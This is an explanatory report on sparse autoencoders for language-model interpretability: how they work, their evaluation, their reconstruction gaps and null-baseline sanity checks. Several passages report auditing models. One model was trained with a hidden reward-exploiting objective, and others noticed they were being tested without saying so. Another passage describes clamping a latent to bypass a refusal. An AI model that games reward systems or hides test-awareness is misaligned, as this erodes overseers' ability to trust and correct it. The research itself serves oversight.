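# Sparse autoencoders: whether the features they find are unique, and whether they can support verification

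## What does a sparse autoencoder do to a model's activations?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger, already trained one. In work on language models, it takes the numbers the model computes at one point while processing a text and rewrites them as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a learned list of thousands or millions. Researchers hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or a mention of food. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal computations produce its behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method to work in the 1990s that broke natural images into sparse sets of basic signals and compared these with the activity of cells in the visual cortex.

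### Activation vectors, the residual stream and neurons

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates these lists. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's information separately. The list of numbers that the network computes for one token at one layer is called an activation vector, written x below. It is dense, meaning nearly all of its entries are non-zero.

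Most SAE work concerns either the MLPs or the residual stream, the running vector for each token that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that at any depth the stream equals the token's initial vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Nothing in the architecture singles out its coordinate axes. An engineer could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it without changing what the model computes, so there is no reason to expect any single coordinate to mean anything on its own.

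Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so these coordinates, called neurons, look more promising to interpret individually. Most neurons don't track a single concept, however, so interpreting a model takes more than cataloguing what each neuron represents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) reports a single neuron in a small one-layer transformer that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

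### Features as directions, and more of them than dimensions

If neurons are the wrong unit, directions may be a better one. According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of fixed directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each dᵢ is the direction of one feature (a property that the model represents), fᵢ is how strongly that feature is present on the current token, and b is a constant offset. A feature may be a complicated, nonlinear function of the text, but the step from strengths to activation vector has to be linear. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts take this form, from a weak version, that some do. The evidence they review supports only the weak version (days of the week, for instance, seem to lie on a circle).

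Under the superposition hypothesis, the sum also has more features than x has dimensions. A space of n dimensions holds only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it holds exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. A network can use these if it tolerates some interference, the spurious signal that one feature produces along the direction of another. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, because two rare features seldom occur on the same token.

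*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a small network trained to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network represented the two most important ones along perpendicular axes and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

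Superposition occurs in toy networks, but in large language models it is still a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can also occur without superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a simple example. If two features each align with one neuron and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, even though the features are still perpendicular. Barez and colleagues add that dictionary methods such as SAEs can return interpretable results even where there is no superposition to undo.

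### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Suppose the picture is right. The task is then to take a large pile of activation vectors and work out both the directions and the strengths. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) identifies this with sparse dictionary learning, an older problem with its own theory of when sparsity forces a single answer. An SAE attacks it with two matrix multiplications:

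z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder, on the first line, multiplies the activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output is the code z. Each entry of z is the activation of one latent, and each latent has a corresponding column of W_dec, called its decoder direction. Together these columns form the dictionary. The decoder, on the second line, adds up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation, to produce the reconstruction x̂. Many papers call these units features, but this report calls them latents because it is disputed whether they match anything the model itself represents. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two terms for the same reason.

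The standard training objective has two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latent activations, and the constant λ sets its weight. The L1 penalty stands in for the number of active latents, which gradient descent cannot minimise directly because the number changes in jumps and its slope is therefore zero almost everywhere. Researchers usually fix every decoder direction at length one. Otherwise, halving all the latent activations and doubling the length of the directions would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

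The researcher chooses the size of the dictionary, so the number of latents is not a count of the model's features. For an MLP layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors. Shi and colleagues list much larger dictionaries, including one with 16 million latents for OpenAI's GPT-4 and one with 34 million for Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, of which only about 12 million ever became active.

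An SAE's encoder is a single matrix multiplication followed by a cut-off, and there are stronger algorithms for sparse dictionary learning. Bricken and colleagues chose not to use them, partly because of scale and partly because a powerful iterative solver might find structure that the language model cannot use, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own MLP layers. The argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues note that later work repeated it without testing it empirically.

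### A worked example

Take a two-dimensional activation space and a dictionary of three directions at 120 degrees to one another, an arrangement that also turns up in trained toy networks:

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Suppose the encoder uses the same three directions, all biases are zero, and σ is the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Suppose the model produces x = (−1, 1.73). The encoder takes the inner product of x with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negatives to zero, so the code is (0, 2, 0). The decoder returns 2 × d₂ = (−1, 1.73), which equals x. The code has three entries where x had two, but only one latent is active. If d₂ meant "Arabic script", the code would be easy to interpret.

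When two features occur together, as in x = 2d₁ + d₂ = (1.5, 0.87), the inner products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, so the code is (1.5, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (1.5, 0). The second latent is 0 although x includes d₂, the first is 1.5 instead of 2, and the squared error is 0.75. These errors come from interference between the two features, which the method relies on being rare.

The L1 penalty pushes activations below their correct values during training, a bias known as shrinkage. For the first vector, with λ = 0.1, the correct code has an error of 0 and a penalty of 0.2, for a total loss of 0.2. Lowering the latent's activation from 2 to 1.95 raises the error to 0.0025 but reduces the penalty to 0.195, so the total loss falls to 0.1975.

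Much of the later design work replaces or supplements this penalty. The main variants enforce sparsity as follows:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty zeroes negative values and charges for the size of the rest.
- TopK keeps the k largest values on each token and zeroes all others, so it needs no penalty on size.
- BatchTopK applies the same budget to a whole batch of tokens, which lets a complicated token use more latents than a plain one.
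- JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents with the help of an approximate gradient.
- Matryoshka SAEs select latents as BatchTopK does but train nested portions of the dictionary, each of which must reconstruct x alone, so that the early latents cannot leave general concepts to specialised later ones.

No variant is best in every case. Barez and colleagues report that variants that reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity do not reliably perform better in use.

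### Three basic measurements

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, which is 1 in the example. For TopK SAEs on real models, k is commonly between 32 and 150.

Explained variance is the share of the variation in activation vectors that the reconstruction reproduces. To compute it, one divides the sum of the squared errors ‖x − x̂‖² over many tokens by the sum of the activation vectors' squared distances from their mean, then subtracts the result from 1. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. For the two vectors above, the squared errors sum to 0.75 and the squared distances to 3.5, so explained variance is about 0.79. Allowing fewer active latents (a lower L0) generally reduces explained variance, so either number is hard to interpret without the other.

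Neither measurement accounts for how the model uses its activations. Squared error weights a direction by how much activations vary along it, but activations can vary a great deal along a direction that hardly affects the output. Shi and colleagues describe a case in which 593 latents of an ordinary SAE clustered around one such direction. Replacing the values along it with values from other inputs, at tokens after the first, barely changed the model's predictions. Researchers therefore also measure the loss increase. They run the language model, replace x by x̂ at the chosen layer, let the remaining layers continue, and record how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standard tests of reconstruction fidelity.

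### How a latent gets its label

Training produces numbered latents without names. Researchers usually name a latent by running a large body of text through the model, collecting the passages that activate it most, and looking for what they share. A person can do this for a few dozen latents. For millions, automated pipelines give the passages to a language model, which writes a short description. A second method compares the latent's decoder direction with the model's output vocabulary and lists the words that the direction makes more likely. Shu and colleagues illustrate both methods with one latent. A passage about cooking and modified starch activates it strongly, and its top output words include "food", "Foods" and "products".

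Such a label is a hypothesis about the latent, and it fits best where the latent fires most strongly. Bricken and colleagues checked the label "Arabic script" on one latent. Arabic text made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired. The share was 25% among its weakest activations and 98% among its strongest. The latent also missed some Arabic, such as several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired instead. Someone who looked only at the passages with the strongest activations would have missed both problems.

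### Transcoders and crosscoders

An SAE reconstructs an activation vector but does not show how the model computed it. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, also through a sparse code, so it can replace that step of the model's computation. Because layers add their outputs to the residual stream, the direct contribution of one transcoder latent to a later one is the first latent's activation times a fixed number that can be calculated from the transcoders' weights. Between SAE latents, the same path passes through the MLP's nonlinearity, so its strength changes with the input. However, the fixed number describes the model only to the extent that the transcoder is accurate. Published comparisons of accuracy conflict. Shi and colleagues cite one in which transcoders match or beat SAEs and another in which they are strictly worse.

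In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later layers. A crosscoder reads the activation vectors of several layers at once, compresses them into one shared code and rebuilds each layer with a separate decoder. A feature that persists through ten layers can therefore appear as one latent instead of ten. Researchers also train crosscoders on two models together to look for what the models have in common.

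### A description after the fact

All of these methods are post-hoc, meaning that the SAE is trained after the language model's training has ended and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The language model wasn't trained to have activations that split neatly into dictionary directions, and it ordinarily runs without the SAE. The SAE learns only from activation vectors, with no signal about how later layers use them, so Bricken and colleagues could treat downstream effects as a separate check on what it had found. They also conceded that an SAE could in principle pick up structure in the text that plays no role in the network's function, and they took no position on whether models really consist of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description".

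Three questions remain about any dictionary trained this way. What parts of the model's own workings does it recover, and how much ends up in the error term? Is the dictionary unique, or could quite different directions fit the same activation vectors equally well? What can anyone verify with it, in the strict sense of proving something about how the model will behave?

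## What do these dictionaries recover, and what do they leave out?

Researchers have found latents with recognisable labels in models ranging from a one-layer transformer to GPT-4. A label describes only the text on which a latent fires. To find out whether the model uses the latent, researchers have to change its activation while the model is running and compare the outputs with and without the change. They call this intervention clamping when they fix the activation at a chosen value and ablation when they set it to zero. Steering means changing activations to push the model's text towards some concept or style.

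### The early demonstrations

In their 2023 study of a one-layer transformer, Bricken and colleagues clamped the "Arabic script" latent to a high value, and the model produced Arabic text. Clamping a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, made it produce base64. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues ran a finer test the same year in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. A language model had to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to" with the right name. They copied latent activations from a run on one sentence into a run on another, a few at a time. Moving the model's answer took fewer changes with latents than with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

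In May 2024, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One latent fired on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers clamped that latent to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Clamping a latent for scam emails led the model to draft one, which it would otherwise have refused to do. These effects are causal, but the researchers hand-picked the latents from millions, so the examples show that some latents drive behaviour but not how many do. The paper on the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4 concentrated on scaling and reconstruction and offered no comparable set of steering results.

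### Dictionaries as working tools

Training an SAE for every layer of a large model is expensive, so a few organisations have trained whole suites and released them for free. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models and for some layers of a third. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists the main successors, which cover Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen models, and adds a suite trained on public text. Google and Alibaba trained their SAEs on private data, so outsiders can't repeat those training runs exactly.

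The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is the most ambitious attempt so far to use dictionaries in building models. It covers every layer of seven models. In one example, a Qwen3 model received a prompt in English and switched to Chinese partway through its answer. The team ranked the latents by how strongly they fired on the faulty answer, found one for Chinese near the top, and suppressed it. The Chinese disappeared and the English answer remained. In another example, activating a latent for classical Chinese turned a modern story into a literary pastiche. The team calls the first case a diagnosis, but suppressing a Chinese-language direction would probably stop the model writing Chinese whatever had caused the switch.

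The team also used latents during training. To reduce language mixing, it added a term to the fine-tuning loss that penalises language-specific latents. To reduce endless repetition, which is rare, it steered the model with repetition latents to induce the fault, then used the outputs as bad examples in reinforcement learning. Both uses can work even if the latents are not the model's own units of computation, as long as they correlate well enough with the faults.

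Anthropic has used dictionaries mostly to audit models. In a 2025 exercise, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded had SAEs among their tools, but they could also search the model's training data, while the fourth team could only talk to the model. The exercise therefore doesn't isolate what the SAEs contributed.

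A later audit, of Claude Sonnet 4.5, gives better causal evidence. Anthropic's researchers looked for latents that became more active on test scenarios during training. The latents whose activity increased most included some for fake or suspicious content, so the model had apparently become better at noticing that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed such representations, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.

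### How predictable the effects are

A latent can affect the output in different ways in different contexts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) ablated the same latent in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all next tokens changed. They used three SAEs of about 65,000 latents each on the small model Gemma-2-2B. They compared each ablation with the model running on the full SAE reconstruction, so that reconstruction error would not be mistaken for an effect of the latent.

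The changes rarely all pointed the same way, as they would if each latent had one fixed effect, such as making "France" more likely. Latents involved in recalling which country a city belongs to more often had effects confined to a few directions. Latents active while the model copied a word from earlier in the prompt, or applied a rule made up for the task, mostly had scattered effects. This is expected for copying, because the right output depends on the word being copied. But it makes a label and a single successful intervention a poor guide to what the latent will do in the next context.

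Better labels also don't make a model much easier to control. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three models and scored each SAE on how well descriptions of its latents predicted when they fired, and on how well the latents steered the model. The rank correlation between the two scores was about 0.30, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was stronger among the sparsest SAEs (0.54 at an L0 of about 50) and absent among the densest. When the researchers selected the latents that most changed the model's next-token probabilities, steering improved by about half over the best earlier selection method, and the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

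### The error term

Anyone who studies only an SAE's latents misses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which researchers sometimes call dark matter. Engels, Smith and Tegmark showed in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that much of it is not random noise, which might have been safe to ignore. They fitted a linear function to predict the SAE's error from the original activation vector. It predicted about half of the error vector and more than 90% of the variation in the error's size from token to token. Larger SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

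The predictable part of the error may include features that a bigger dictionary would learn. In the researchers' tests, the half that a linear function could not predict contained fewer of these unlearned features. It also accounted for a proportionate share of the drop in performance when they ran the model on reconstructions.

When OpenAI's researchers inserted the reconstruction from their 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, its next-token loss rose to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer was usually equivalent to cutting training compute by a factor of between ten and a hundred or more. Tracing a computation through several layers requires several SAEs at once, which may increase the loss further.

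Bushnaq also explained why published scores tend to look better than this. An increase in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes far more training than an increase from 4.5 to 5.0, but papers usually report both on the same linear scale. Many also report "loss recovered", which compares the SAE with replacing the whole activation vector with zeros, a baseline that almost anything beats easily. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 work, agreed in a reply that this measure gives misleadingly large numbers. Nanda agreed in general, but pointed out that the right scaling curve is hard to find, so any conversion from loss to compute is rough.

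Dictionaries also tend to miss rare concepts. A latent lowers the reconstruction error only on the tokens where it fires, so training gains little from a latent for a rare concept. Templeton and colleagues found that Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough when asked, but their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. For several families of concepts, they also compared how often each concept occurred in the training data with whether it had a latent. Concepts became more likely than not to have one at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, or roughly one in twelve million for the largest dictionary. A trigger phrase that an attacker planted in a model could easily be rarer than that.

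### Distortion by a few huge activations

Explained variance can also hide a large error. In many language models, a few entries of the residual stream take enormous values on a few tokens, often the first in the text. Early MLP layers write these massive activations, and later attention layers use them to direct attention to unimportant tokens. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) found that these activations put between 70% and 99.9% of all activation variance along a single direction in the middle layers of ten models.

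Call the dominant direction's share of the variance w. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, so nearly all of its error lies elsewhere, and

unexplained share overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share outside the dominant direction.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance (w ≈ 0.999). Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on this model that explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside that direction. Most of what distinguishes one ordinary token from another probably lies in the variance outside the dominant direction.

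The same dominant direction distorts judgements about which latents matter. One latent that points along it could reconstruct it, but so could several that each point partly along it, if their sideways components cancel. Training a TopK SAE does not penalise large activations, so it does not favour the simpler solution. Ablating one member of such a group breaks the cancellation and hurts the model's predictions, which makes the latent look important. To check this explanation, the researchers removed only the sideways part of each top-ranked latent's contribution, leaving the dominant direction intact. In the four models they tested, this did on average 88% to 100% of the damage of removing the whole latent. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most "important" latents had no counterpart in a second training run. A large ablation effect is therefore weaker evidence of a latent's importance than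 it appears, because the dictionary itself can create the dependence that the ablation exposes.

Delisle and Tan propose subtracting the dominant direction, training the SAE on what remains, and adding the direction back to the reconstruction. This cut the error outside that direction by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% in the other models they tested, so most of the missing variance has some other cause. Their SAEs were small and were trained on only five million tokens. In the published Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI GPT-2 dictionaries, the unexplained share of variance is almost the same with or without the dominant direction. In Gemma Scope 2, it is typically about twice as large without it. In Qwen-Scope, it is about a hundred times as large, but the difference almost disappears after excluding the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme values, which the Qwen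 team also filtered out in training.

### Comparisons with probes

A reconstruction with gaps might still be useful if the latents made some practical task easier, such as detecting from a model's activations whether a user's request is harmful. The standard tool for detection is a linear probe, a simple classifier that researchers train directly on activation vectors with labelled examples. An SAE computes its code from the activation vector, so the code can't contain any information that the vector lacks. But the latents could already represent useful concepts, so that a classifier trained on them would need fewer examples or be less affected by bad ones.

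Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested those conditions in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). They assembled 113 classification datasets and made the task harder with few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, or test data unlike the training data. For the SAE probes, they chose the latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes and fitted a classifier to those. They then compared several methods and kept whichever did best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options brought no consistent improvement over ordinary methods alone. The researchers also used SAE latents to find some mislabelled examples and accidental cues in the datasets, but found that ordinary probes could reveal them too.

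Google DeepMind's team got a similar result in March 2025 on detecting harmful requests. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get round a model's safety training) absent from their training data. No single latent did well. A classifier using about twenty latents fit the training distribution but did clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the SAEs on chat data closed roughly half the gap. The team announced that it would give SAE research lower priority.

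### Comparisons on steering

*AxBench* (2025), by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compared SAEs with other methods for steering, as the probing studies had for detection. Each method had to work a given concept into a Gemma 2 model's answers to ordinary instructions. A language model graded every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any one of them is zero. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains few parameters, averaged about 0.62, and SAE latents about 0.17. The simplest steering vector, the difference between average activations with and without the concept, reached only about 0.24, so fixed steering directions in general accounted for much of the shortfall.

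Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the fault lay with the labels, which a language model had written for the SAE latents in *AxBench*. They instead looked for latents that fired on posts with a given tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag posts by topic. They kept the 50 best matches for each site and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent, where *AxBench* had used one strength for all. On several sites the latents then steered about as well as the LoRA baseline, though usually still less well than prompting.

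The reply succeeds on its main point, that the dictionaries contain better steering directions than the earlier scores suggested. It makes a weaker case for the method as a practical tool. The pipeline needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. It also keeps only the concepts that happen to have a good latent, which may not include the one a user wants to steer. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, and see its value mainly in research, as a causal check on labels.

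### Discovery, and the position in late 2026

*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) offers a broader defence of SAEs. In every comparison above, the experimenter named the concept beforehand. When the concept is known, one can collect examples of it and train a probe, and there is little reason to expect an unsupervised method to do better. An SAE is useful when nobody knows what to look for, because it produces a list of candidate concepts. One of the paper's examples is a search for properties of news headlines that predict whether readers click on them.

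The distinction fits the record well. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began with a list of latents that had changed, and the list included suspicion of fake content without anyone having to predict it. But discovery can tolerate an imperfect list, because a spurious candidate only takes time to check and a missing one goes unnoticed. Showing that a model has no dangerous feature requires a complete list, and completeness is not part of the defence.

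The large laboratories have meanwhile moved towards using whatever methods work on a given problem. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's team described its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with measurable results. A year later, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now gives more weight to work that could help safety within about 18 months, such as catching misaligned reasoning that a model does not put into words.

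Some of that work replaces the sparse code with prose. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), one language model describes an activation vector in words and another rebuilds the vector from the description. In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method found cases in which the model represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The earlier audit had used latents for the same kind of finding.

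Researchers still use sparse dictionaries. The May issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes work that uses latents' connections to later parts of a model to predict which latents will steer it, and the June issue introduces SAEs that work on averages over a whole turn of conversation. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, raises a more radical doubt. Cammarata now thinks that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition, and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are. In an old image model whose last layer had seemed too tangled to interpret, ordinary improvements to the architecture made at least 99% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers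 could study the neurons directly and would have much less need for sparse dictionaries.

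## Do good scores show that the learned features belong to the model?

A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and have latents that are easy to label, yet still miss the directions the model uses. With tens of thousands of latents, almost any concept will match some of them by chance. A dictionary can also pick up regularities in the text, whether or not the model uses them.

Researchers use a null test to check whether good scores show that the learned features belong to the model. They build a version of the dictionary, or of the model, that lacks the property being tested for, and score it in the same way. If a dictionary of random directions scores 0.70 and a trained one scores 0.72, a score of 0.70 isn't evidence that a dictionary has found anything. The trained dictionary may still have found real features, but the score doesn't reflect them. A later section covers a related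 check, whether two training runs find the same latents.

### A test with known answers

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from known features. They drew 3,200 random feature directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each vector by adding about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with exactly 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. For each true feature, they found the decoder direction with the highest cosine similarity to it, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular.

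When all features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them, so the data contained enough information to find them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the same data but recovered almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

In a more realistic version, the most common features appeared in about one vector in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four SAEs had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

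These percentages count every feature equally, which makes the failure look worse than it is for everyday purposes. Given the experiment's frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for slightly over half of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. But explained variance did not show the difference between the two. The true features at their true strengths would have explained all of the variance, so 0.71 was well short of the best possible score, which nobody knows for a real model.

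The artificial features occurred independently of one another, unlike concepts in text. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the test on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again came closest to the true directions. Its advantage did not carry over to real language models, where deliberately weakened TopK SAEs scored about as close to the trained version as weakened SAEs of other designs did to theirs.

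### Dictionaries with a random half

Real models come without an answer key, so the researchers crippled the SAEs instead. They fixed part of each SAE at random values and trained the rest as usual, on 500 million tokens:

- With a frozen decoder, the dictionary's directions stay random and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, chance decides what each latent responds to, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
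- With a soft-frozen decoder, each direction can move but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

Korznikov and colleagues compared these baselines with fully trained SAEs on several standard measures. For probing, they trained a classifier on the one or five latents that differed most between examples with and without a concept. For causal editing, they used RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether editing latents changes one fact without disturbing others. For example, an edit might change the model's answer for which country Paris is in to Japan, while its answer for the language spoken there remains French. The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160. For each baseline, it shows the better-scoring way of drawing random directions.

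| Model and dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12: fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 16: fully trained | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.53 |
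| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.49 |

They also measured interpretability by giving a language model an automatically generated description of a latent and 100 passages, half of which activated it. The model guessed which passages those were, and was right 90% of the time for the trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

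Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Their summary figures compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline scored best on each measure. For probing, that was the frozen decoder (0.69, against 0.72 for the trained SAE), and for editing, it was the soft-frozen decoder (0.73, against 0.72).

### How random is the soft-frozen decoder?

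The case for a match rests mostly on the soft-frozen decoder, so its strength depends on how little that baseline can learn. The researchers argue that it can learn almost nothing about the model's features. They calculate that in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the chance that any of 73,728 random directions starts with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is below one in 10³¹⁵. No latent could therefore move all the way to the feature.

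The calculation rules out a perfect match, but a partial match is easy. Let r be a latent's random starting direction and u any direction perpendicular to it, both of length one. The direction

d = 0.8r + 0.6u

also has length one. Its cosine with r is 0.8, so it satisfies the constraint, and its cosine with u is 0.6. Random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so u can be almost any feature. Without training, the best match among 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. The encoder is also free to learn, so nothing random constrains when a latent fires.

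Results with tighter constraints suggest that this learned part matters. A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with its random start can still reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a feature perpendicular to that start. SAEs with this constraint had an explained variance of 0.69 and an editing score of 0.68. When the same kind of decoder was completely frozen, these fell to 0.43 and 0.56. Much of the performance therefore came from a small learned component, and how close a latent stays to its random start is a poor guide to how much it has learned.

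The soft-frozen result still counts against one common use of SAEs. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees. If decoder directions that far from the model's own can get high editing scores, a high score can't show that a direction is the model's own.

### What survives on the frozen baselines

Trained SAEs reconstruct activations clearly better than SAEs with a fully frozen encoder or decoder. They are also more interpretable, at least compared with frozen-encoder SAEs, in which only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Freezing the decoder is a weak test of interpretability and probing scores, because both depend on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines.

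The editing results need to be read differently, because an edit with no effect should score about 0.5. The score averages how often the target fact changed and how often the other facts stayed the same, and such an edit fails the first part and passes the second. One frozen dictionary on Llama-3-8B confirms this. It explained none of the variance and performed at chance in probing, yet scored 0.485 for editing. The trained SAE on that model scored only 0.53, so its near-tie with the baselines shows mainly that none of the dictionaries could edit much. The same holds at layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B. At layer 12, where editing worked, the trained SAE scored 0.22 above this no-effect level, the frozen encoder 0.14 and the frozen decoder about 0.05.

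The null test most weakens the evidence from single-latent probing. Guessing scores 0.5, but *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), the standard collection of SAE tests, reports about 0.65 for probes on the residual stream's own coordinates at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The trained SAE does not score much higher, at 0.72, and the frozen decoder closes more than half of that gap. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one will usually separate the examples fairly well, whatever the dictionary has learned. The trained SAE's lead is larger when the probe uses five latents.

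Korznikov and colleagues ran each condition three times. The trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, in 21 of 30 for single-latent probing and in 20 of 30 for editing. With so few runs, a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the trained SAEs and the baselines perform equally well. Still, a raw score means little without a baseline. The researchers present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not as a verdict on SAEs. They recommend that anyone who proposes a new SAE design train the three baselines alongside it and report the gap on each measure.

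A score is easier to judge against a ceiling as well as a floor. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a ceiling for GPT-2 Small on the task of completing sentences about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier work had shown which properties of the sentence the model uses, such as the name of the person who receives the drink. For each value of a property, they averaged the activation vectors over sentences with that value and subtracted the average over all sentences. Some SAEs trained on sentences from the task could edit these properties about as well as the resulting dictionary, which was built with full knowledge of the task. Few such ceilings exist because each task needs a separate study.

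### SAEs on random transformers

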